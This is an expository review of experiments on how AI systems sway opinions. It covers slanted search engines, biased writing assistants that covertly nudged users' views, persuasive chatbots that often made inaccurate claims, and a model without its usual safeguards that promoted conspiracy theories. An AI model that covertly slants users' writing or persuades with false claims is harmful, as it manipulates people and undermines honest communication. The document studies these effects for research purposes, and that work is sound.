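The measures differ, so the last column below gives only a rough comparison. The figures for search and voice assistants are increases in the share of people choosing a candidate, while the others are shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

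| Source of influence | Candidates | What voters knew | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted search, US | Gillard, Abbott | Almost nothing | 18.6 |
| Voice assistant, three rounds, US | Morrison, Shorten | Almost nothing | About 50 |
| Slanted search, India | Gandhi, Kejriwal, Modi | A lot | 3.6 |
| Slanted search, one to three times, US | Clinton, Trump | A lot | 7 to 11 |
| Chatbots not told to persuade, US | Biden, Trump | Probably a lot | 1.5 to 2.3 |
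| Chatbot arguing for Harris, US | Harris, Trump | Probably a lot | Nearly 4, among Trump supporters |
| Chatbots arguing for a candidate, Canada and Poland | Leading candidates in each country | Probably a fair amount | About 10, among opponents' supporters |

The effects were largest when participants had barely heard of the candidates. We would expect this if new information matters most to people who have little, but the experiments also differed in country, participants and materials. Familiarity might also help explain why chatbots had more effect in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Mark Carney and Karol Nawrocki were newcomers to electoral politics, while Trump was running for president for the third time. But American voters may also have been more firmly attached to their parties, and Lin and colleagues' experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations.

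None of these studies observed how anyone voted. Epstein and Robertson asked people whom they would choose if they had to vote that day, and Lin and colleagues asked about candidate preference, likelihood of voting and vote choice. Fisher and colleagues measured policy opinions and how people allocated imaginary budgets. People's leanings can also shift without changing which candidate they prefer. In Potter and colleagues' study, Trump supporters' average leaning towards Biden rose by 2.5 points, but about 96% of them still preferred Trump after the conversation.

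## Writing assistants that suggest one side's sentences

In the experiments on search engines and chatbots, people read or heard one side's case. A writing assistant can also put that case into people's own writing. Many email programs and word processors offer to finish a sentence when the writer pauses. To find out whether these suggestions affect opinions as well as prose, researchers ask people to write a short essay on a disputed question while a language model offers completions that favour one answer. The participants then answer a survey on the same question.

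### Is social media good for society?

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind on a public issue, published as *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after participants stopped typing, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key.

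The assistants strongly affected what people wrote. Among people who wrote unaided, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would argue for its side, which would raise those shares to about 44% and 55%. On average, the posts moved 0.5 standard deviations towards the assistant's side.

Opinions in the later survey moved less than half as far. Of the people who used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 in the other direction. With about 500 people per group, the study would usually detect only effects of about 0.18 or larger, so the true effects could well be somewhat smaller.

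Participants received $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and some may have accepted suggestions just to finish. People who wrote for less than 160 seconds produced the most slanted posts, but the posts of people who took four to six minutes still differed from unaided writers' posts by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants with an assistant also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

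A bigger weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't record participants' opinions beforehand. They worried that people who had stated a view would feel committed to it, so they asked at the end what participants had thought before the task. Even these recollections had shifted towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the study can't reliably show whether the assistants persuaded opponents or only encouraged people who already agreed.

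### Testing, executions and fracking

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. For some of them, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the survey included questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

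On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The standard deviation of answers on such a scale can't be much above 2, so the shift was at least about 0.2 standard deviations, and would be close to 0.4 if the standard deviation was 1.2.

The second experiment asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote, which the 2023 study had not done. Each person then wrote about a randomly assigned topic: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4, and they leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote unaided did not.

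Few participants realised that the assistant favoured one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported that about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most of them denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 study, 30% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant opposed the view they remembered holding, compared with 10% when it supported that view.

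In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither step detectably reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers: "nothing helped". But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, such as a warning that reduced the shift by a quarter. If the researchers split the 1,097 people evenly into four groups, they would usually detect a difference between two groups only if it was at least about 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.14 if people's earlier opinions closely predicted their later ones. Warnings did help in some experiments on openly persuasive conversations, which the next section covers.

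### Why writing might change the writer's mind

In one example from the second experiment, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Such a suggestion could change a writer's mind in several ways. The argument may be new to her. She may accept the sentence and later infer from her own essay that she opposes executions, or adjust her survey answer to avoid contradicting what she wrote. Since reading a finished sentence takes less effort than composing one, she may never think of the arguments she would have come up with herself. Or she may take the suggestion as a sign of what most people, or well-informed people, think.

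Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the first explanation by showing a third group in the testing experiment the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before they wrote. The list had less effect than the live suggestions, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the whole shift. The researchers conclude that people were influenced partly by working the biased viewpoints into their own writing. That is plausible, but the timing also differed. People could skim the list once and forget it, whereas a suggestion appeared whenever they paused. A closer comparison would show the same suggestions at the same moments without letting people insert them.

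If people infer their opinions from what they have written, those who accept more suggestions should change their opinions more. Jakesch and colleagues found a strong influence on people who often accepted suggestions, but people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of them, so self-selection could explain this. In the testing experiment, about 30% of people with the assistant accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes were still closer to its position than those of unaided writers. Self-selection probably doesn't explain that result, because people who refused every suggestion are likely to have disagreed with the assistant to begin with. The assistant therefore seems able to change people's attitudes even if they don't copy its words. These people may still have made its arguments in their own words, in which case they could have inferred their views from their essays.

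The best evidence on effort comes from *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. Many said they broke off their own train of thought to judge whether they agreed with a suggestion. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could always delete the text.

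Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing suggestions on a topic, such as mental health, strongly predicted that people would write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. This fits the idea that suggestions crowd out the writer's own thoughts, but part of the link could arise because the model continued whatever the participant had typed. Someone who had begun a sentence about mental health would get more suggestions about it.

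Neither set of experiments directly tested whether people treat suggestions as a sign of what others think. Most participants in the 2023 study credited the assistant with expertise, and only 15% of those whose views it contradicted thought it lacked knowledge. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees began to believe the suggestions because they sounded as if they were written by someone who had researched the topic. Researchers could test this explanation by labelling the same suggestions as the output of a random text generator or as the majority view.

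The failure of warnings is also inconclusive, because a writer who learns that the assistant is biased may still find its point about the Eighth Amendment convincing, and her essay will still contain that point.

### Later opinions and real decisions

All these surveys took place in the same sitting as the writing, with no follow-up days or weeks later. The effect of arguments that are just fresh in someone's mind might fade by the evening, while a person who has concluded that she opposes the death penalty might go on opposing it. A delayed survey would therefore help explain the shift as well as show how long it lasts. The experiments also don't show whether repeated use adds to the effect. The closest evidence, described in a later section, comes from a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks.

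Changing the opinions people give on a survey may also have little effect on what they decide. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, asked 672 people to evaluate two candidates for a job as a financial analyst, Jennifer and John. The assistant's suggestions about Jennifer emphasised competence, warmth or neither, while those about John were always neutral. The suggestions clearly changed how people described Jennifer, and those emphasising competence made people rate her as less warm and friendly. But participants could see their written evaluations while they rated the candidates, so they may have been summarising what they had written.

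The share of participants who would hire Jennifer was 44% after suggestions about competence, 41% after neutral ones and 39% after suggestions about warmth. These differences could be due to chance, but with about 220 people per group, the study would usually detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more. The researchers also report that suggestions about competence closed a gap in recommended salaries. Participants offered Jennifer $984 less than John after neutral suggestions and $356 less after suggestions about competence, and only the first gap was statistically significant. But the researchers tested each gap against zero, not against the other, so this doesn't establish that the suggestions changed the gap.

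### Ordinary models and full drafts

The assistants in the opinion experiments had instructions to favour one side, but models without such instructions can also introduce a slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. According to software that scored each post's stance, one model, Gemma 3, moved posts in favour of feminism, abortion and every other topic except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. No writers took part, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have accepted the changes. LinkedIn offered a similar tool for rewriting posts for more than two years.

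People often accept the text an AI suggests. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposition. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23% of the drafts, and 63% of the time they preferred the AI's version to their own. Readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated the writers about 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, when they read the AI-assisted paragraphs.

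Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that AI tends to have this effect, they found no detectable difference in how often people edited or preferred the drafts. Choosing the draft closest to the writer's stance from among several cut the added extremity by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The study measured how writers came across to readers, not whether their own opinions changed.

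In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), AI assistance seemed to make essays more neutral. The researchers randomly gave 55 of 100 people access to a chatbot while they wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people without access. But those 27 chose to rely on it, and people with no firm opinion may be more likely to let a chatbot write for them, which could explain some of the difference. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem. The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Röttger and colleagues, whose models always received the writer's own position.

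A slanted edit can affect readers even if the writer's opinion stays the same. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled what could happen when such posts circulate. In their model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the edited opinions they see from others. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, gives their original opinion a weight of 20%, and uses an assistant that moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The first edit moves a post by only 0.02, but if x is the opinion on which everyone eventually settles:

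x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.7)

This gives x ≈ 0.557, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit. With a weight of 80% on the original opinion, the shift would be about 0.005. As in the simulations of recommenders, the long-run result depends on how strongly people hold to their original views. None of the co-writing experiments measured how strongly they do.

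## Conversations meant to persuade: how far one session moves opinion

A chatbot can argue a case at length and answer objections, whereas the biased writing assistants could only offer phrases. To test how persuasive chatbots are, researchers usually ask participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a language model that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. A randomly assigned control group gives the same ratings but has no persuasive conversation.

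Researchers need a control group because ratings also change for reasons other than persuasion. Suppose a landlord who would normally rate a rent cap at 40 rates it at 30 after an argument with a tenant. If the model argues against each person's first answer, it will argue for the cap. She may return to 40 whatever it says, and subtracting her first rating from her second would count those 10 points as persuasion. People in a control group drift back in the same way, so subtracting their average change corrects for this. If the average rises from 40 to 52 after persuasive conversations and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the estimated effect is 12 minus 3, or 9 points.

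The control group's task also matters. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted with a model about travel. Six of the 12 topics concerned people's dealings with chatbots, and talking to one, even about travel, might change someone's views on those topics. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave one control group a conversation about board games and another a fixed message about them, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

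### Training, instructions and facts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position compared with the control group. They moved those who had disagreed with that position 15.2 points.

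If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 28 points, the 9.4-point effect is roughly a third of a standard deviation. A control group can't rule out demand effects, because only people in the persuasive conversations know which answer the chatbot was pushing. Demand effects of 0.13 standard deviations, the bounds de Quidt and colleagues estimated, would account for about 40% of the 9.4 points. But part of the effect remained a month later (see the next section), so demand effects are unlikely to explain most of it.

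The researchers also varied the models and their instructions:

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
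| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the user's opinion most, and used it to pick replies. Further training of this kind raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, though commercial models gained much less. A small model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect.

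Telling the model to use facts moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, was less effective than the basic instruction. Personalisation added less than one point with every method tested, even when the researchers trained the system on people's age, politics and stated reasons. This suggests that the same arguments work about equally well on most people, so tailoring them adds little.

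Argyle and colleagues had also found little benefit from tailoring, and none from conversation. They used GPT-4 to try to move 3,681 Americans away from their views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to their background, and others had a six-turn conversation. The effects were about 2.5 to 4 points, and no format was clearly more persuasive than the others. This result may be compatible with the British experiments, where conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message. A 41% gain on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points is 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the American experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5.

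The reason all the American effects were so small is less clear, given that every message opposed the participant's own view. GPT-4 was an older model, and the topics were familiar and divisive, so people may have heard most of the arguments before. Conversations in which the model only asked questions, without adding arguments, tended to have the least effect, which fits the idea that much of the persuasion comes from information.

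Hackenburg and colleagues tested that idea by counting checkable factual claims. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so other effects of the instructions, such as a change in how confident the model sounded, could explain part of the link.

The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% with instructions to use facts and 78% with other instructions. Being false doesn't seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its inaccurate claims increased slightly but its persuasiveness did not. Models may make more errors when they have to produce many claims quickly.

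The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's opinions by 15.9 points. It made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. As in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, people may have changed their minds because they formed new beliefs, some of them false, while their preferences stayed the same.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

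A chatbot's effect on opinion matters more if it exceeds that of existing campaign methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared them in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, chatbots argued that immigrants without legal status should be able to pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. The share of participants who agreed rose by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second advertisement.

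Chatbots also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. The advertisement on this issue appeared as a blank page because of a technical fault, so Chen and colleagues used data from an earlier study for the comparison. After adjusting for differences between the samples, they estimated that the advertisement would have raised opposition by 5.9 points. All these figures are based on the share of people who ended up agreeing with the chatbot, so they aren't comparable with the 9.4 points above, which is an average movement along a scale.

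The chatbots also had much more time to make their case. The model wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, several times what an announcer can read out in a minute. The experiment therefore shows, as expected, that a long conversation moves a willing person further than a short advertisement does, but not which would win a campaign more votes for the same money.

In the second experiment, Grok 4 and three newer models argued against each participant's stated view. The effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues also reused Hackenburg and colleagues' instructions to rely on facts, which made no difference overall. With those instructions, GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points instead of 20.4, while Claude's and Grok's were about 3 points higher. In the first experiment, the instructions had also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, while Claude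 and Grok became more persuasive by less than one point. Telling a model to rely on facts therefore doesn't always make it more persuasive, and there is stronger evidence that it weakens the GPT models than that it helps Claude and Grok.

Without the instructions to use facts, GPT-5 often urged people to take a concrete step, such as calling their state representative, and conversations with more of this urging had larger effects. But a model may be more likely to suggest such a step to someone who is already starting to agree.

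### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Comparing AI with human experts is a harder test than comparing it with an advertisement, because experts can also respond to what a person says. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on British policies, and how much further the AI moved them.

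| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

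Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on opinion rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

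The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI had written 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the number of claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

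This is good evidence that the AI's lead came from how much it could write in the time available rather than from better judgement about what to say. Even the slowed AI wrote a little more than the coached debaters, roughly 350 words per conversation against 280. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns at 55 words per message, and theirs averaged 4.7 turns at 59 words. The researchers limited speed and length at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

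The rules also made the human persuaders slower than they might be elsewhere, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and they could use only text. A friend, or a campaign volunteer with ready-made answers, might do better.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a model leads people to act, since a person can rate a cause more highly and still do nothing for it. After the conversation, British participants were invited to sign real petitions on causes including electoral reform and nuclear disarmament. Signing meant giving a name and email address and agreeing to receive updates. In two experiments with 14,779 people, persuasive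 conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, persuasive conversations also raised the share of an earned bonus that people gave to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9 percentage points.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not tend to produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, the true correlation could still be around 0.5 in either experiment.

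Other results give better reason to think that the two effects differ. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among those who already did. Someone who has long wanted electoral reform needs only a prompt to sign. A conversation can therefore have a large effect on behaviour even if it changes hardly anyone's attitude.

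For the final experiment on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The estimate of the AI's 15p lead is fairly precise (11p to 18p). The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is less precise, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

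These were real choices, so they are better evidence of influence than a rating on a scale. But the stakes were low, and participants chose minutes after the conversation, with money the researchers had just given them. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage because they were typing to people instead of talking to them as they normally would.

### A warning before the conversation

If people are easier to persuade when they don't expect it, a warning might protect them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments on 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a model, some participants read that language models aren't always accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (95% confidence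 interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable further effect.

The reduction is convincing, but its size is less certain than that interval suggests. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and type of argument, then averaged the percentages. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning. The study also had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation. Since the model's arguments mostly opposed people's first answers, some of the 8.4 points may be the kind of drift described at the start of this section, as the researchers acknowledge. A warning can also create its own demand effect, because people who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that a chatbot changed their mind.

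Warnings had no detectable effect on users of the biased writing assistants. A chatbot's argument may be easier to resist than a phrase that has become part of your own essay. But the writing experiment may have been too small to detect a difference even if warnings had halved the assistants' influence, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### People who agree to talk

All these experiments fix conditions that people normally control. The participants had signed up for a paid study, the researchers chose the topic, and nearly everyone stayed to answer the final questions. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave the conversation after two turns without losing pay, and they stayed for seven on average. That suggests they found the conversation interesting, but they had already set aside the time. In a real campaign, a rival would argue the other side, but nobody did so in these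 experiments.

The effects therefore describe the people who have the conversation, not everyone who could have it. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 9.4 points, but only one voter in 100 talks to it for nine minutes. The average effect across all voters is then 0.09 points. An advertisement that moves its viewers by 1 point but reaches half of all voters would have an average effect of 0.5 points, about five times as large.

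Voters who would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may also be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants. To find out, researchers could offer a persuasive chatbot to a random half of a large group, without paying anyone to use it, and later survey both halves, including people who never opened it. A later section describes an experiment that came closer to ordinary use by having a chatbot argue covertly while people used it for other things.

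## How long the effects of a conversation last

The effects in the previous section come from ratings people gave minutes after talking to a model. Some researchers contacted their participants again days or weeks later and repeated the questions. The usual summary is persistence, the share of the immediate effect that remains:

persistence = later effect / immediate effect

Suppose 500 people argue with a chatbot, another 500 form a control group, and the conversation moves opinion by 10 points. A month later, 300 people from each group answer again, and the effect is 4 points, so persistence is 40%. That figure is much less certain than it looks, because both effects are estimates. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for each person's first answer, the standard errors are about 1.3 points for the immediate effect and 1.6 for the later one. Treating the two errors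 as independent:

standard error of persistence ≈ √(1.6² + 0.4² × 1.3²) / 10 ≈ 0.17

Estimated persistence is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 74%. If every participant had returned for the follow-up, the interval would be 13% to 67%. If the effect had been 4 points at first and 1.6 points later, persistence would also be 40%, but the interval would be −44% to 124%.

Dropout can also bias the figure. If the 40% who didn't return had also moved by 10 points, persistence across all participants would be between 24%, if they had kept none of the change, and 64%, if they had kept all of it.

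### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the most durable effect. In the first experiment, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. A random 60% then had a three-round conversation in which the model tried to refute their evidence, while the rest discussed a neutral topic.

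The conversations about conspiracy theories lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral ones did. Of the people who had them, 27.4% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Belief had hardly changed when the researchers asked again after 10 days and after two months. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31). The researchers calculated that even if the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had all gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points, or about three-quarters of the immediate effect.

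In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the study. *Editorial Expression of Concern*, Phelan's summary, reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The figures above come from the original version. The corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, includes 748 people from the first experiment, and its summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The errors don't seem to undermine the main finding, but the two-month result still depends on the study's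 first experiment alone, because its second had no follow-up.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether such conversations also make people more sceptical of new conspiracy theories. Participants suspected a plot behind either the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations within days of each event lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

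Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, police charged another man with trying to kill him. Among the 58% of believers who answered a new survey, those who'd had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, 84% of believers returned a month later, and the conversation had no detectable effect on their suspicions about a shooting at a church in Michigan (−0.5 points, −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had come back. The researchers didn't ask about the original theory again in either follow-up, so neither measured persistence in the sense above.

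### Policies and candidates after a month

The effects on policy views faded much more. In one of their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The conversations had moved opinion by about 9 points, and 36% to 42% of that effect, a little over 3 points, remained.

A single follow-up can't show how the effect changes afterwards. If the effect shrinks at a constant rate and 40% of it remains after a month, it halves about every 23 days and is almost gone after six months. But it might instead have dropped to 3 or 4 points in the first week and then stayed there. The long-run outcome in the simulations of recommenders depends on a similar unknown, the return rate.

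The figure is similar for candidates. Lin and colleagues' conversations moved some American voters by nearly four points, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that roughly a third of that effect, or about 1.3 points, remained when the researchers contacted participants a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also described the American effects as weaker but still evident.

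That third may not be directly comparable with the British figures. According to Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Lin and colleagues measured persistence by predicting each person's follow-up answer from their answers just before and just after the conversation. They treated the weight on the second of these as the share of the change that lasted. This method uses more of the data than comparing groups, but it loses the protection of random assignment, so something other than the conversation could affect both the answer just after it and the follow-up answer.

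Random noise in survey answers is a bigger problem. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, but 20% of the variation in answers at each survey is noise. The first two answers are imperfect measures of the same opinion, so each helps to predict the third. The method would report persistence of about 44%, even though no opinions had changed. Real changes in opinion reduce this error but don't eliminate it.

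Costello, Rabb and colleagues used the same method in the Kirk experiment. They estimated that 12% of the change in people's beliefs about Kirk carried over to beliefs about the church shooting, and 19% to other conspiracy theories. These percentages didn't differ detectably between people who'd had the debunking conversation and people who hadn't. The researchers expected this because any change in belief should partly last. But noise could produce the same result, so they seem right to call the evidence merely suggestive.

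### Less confident, but not more

A conversation can also change how sure people are of a view. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik report an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed issues such as housing or immigration with a nationally representative sample. It was randomly assigned to challenge each person's view, reinforce it or stay neutral. The challenges lowered people's confidence in their beliefs by about 4 percentage points on average, and the effect was still present 10 to 21 days later. Attempts to reinforce beliefs worked less reliably. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which seems to describe the same experiment, found no evidence that they worked at all.

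The two accounts give different sample sizes, 1,293 adults "across both waves" and 1,968 in total. If 1,968 people took the first survey, about a third of them dropped out.

Chatbots may still be able to make people more certain. People probably feel strongly about issues they consider important, and someone who already rates her confidence at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90. She may also learn less from three rounds of agreement than from three rounds of objections, which may include several she had never considered.

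### Promoting a conspiracy theory, then correcting it

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, in four experiments on 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

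After the model had promoted a theory to participants, the researchers told them that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. With the standard model, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level.

This shows that a correction can reverse the effect, but not how long the effect would have lasted without one. The correction was also about as strong as a correction can be. It came immediately, answered the specific claims each participant had just read, and included the researchers' admission that they had deceived the participant. Someone who hears a false claim from a chatbot and comes across a general fact-check two months later gets much less help. The participants were also unsure about the theories to begin with, so the correction may have worked better on them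 than it would on committed believers.

As with the petitions in the previous section, the conversations changed what people believed and what they were willing to do by different amounts. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after talking to one of four newer models, although nobody published these posts. Models that argued against the theory cut the proportion of participants who would probably share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Models that argued for it raised that proportion by about 9 points at most, even when they had raised belief by around 20 points.

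When researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without that instruction. It remained about as good at refuting them. One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Four conversations in four weeks

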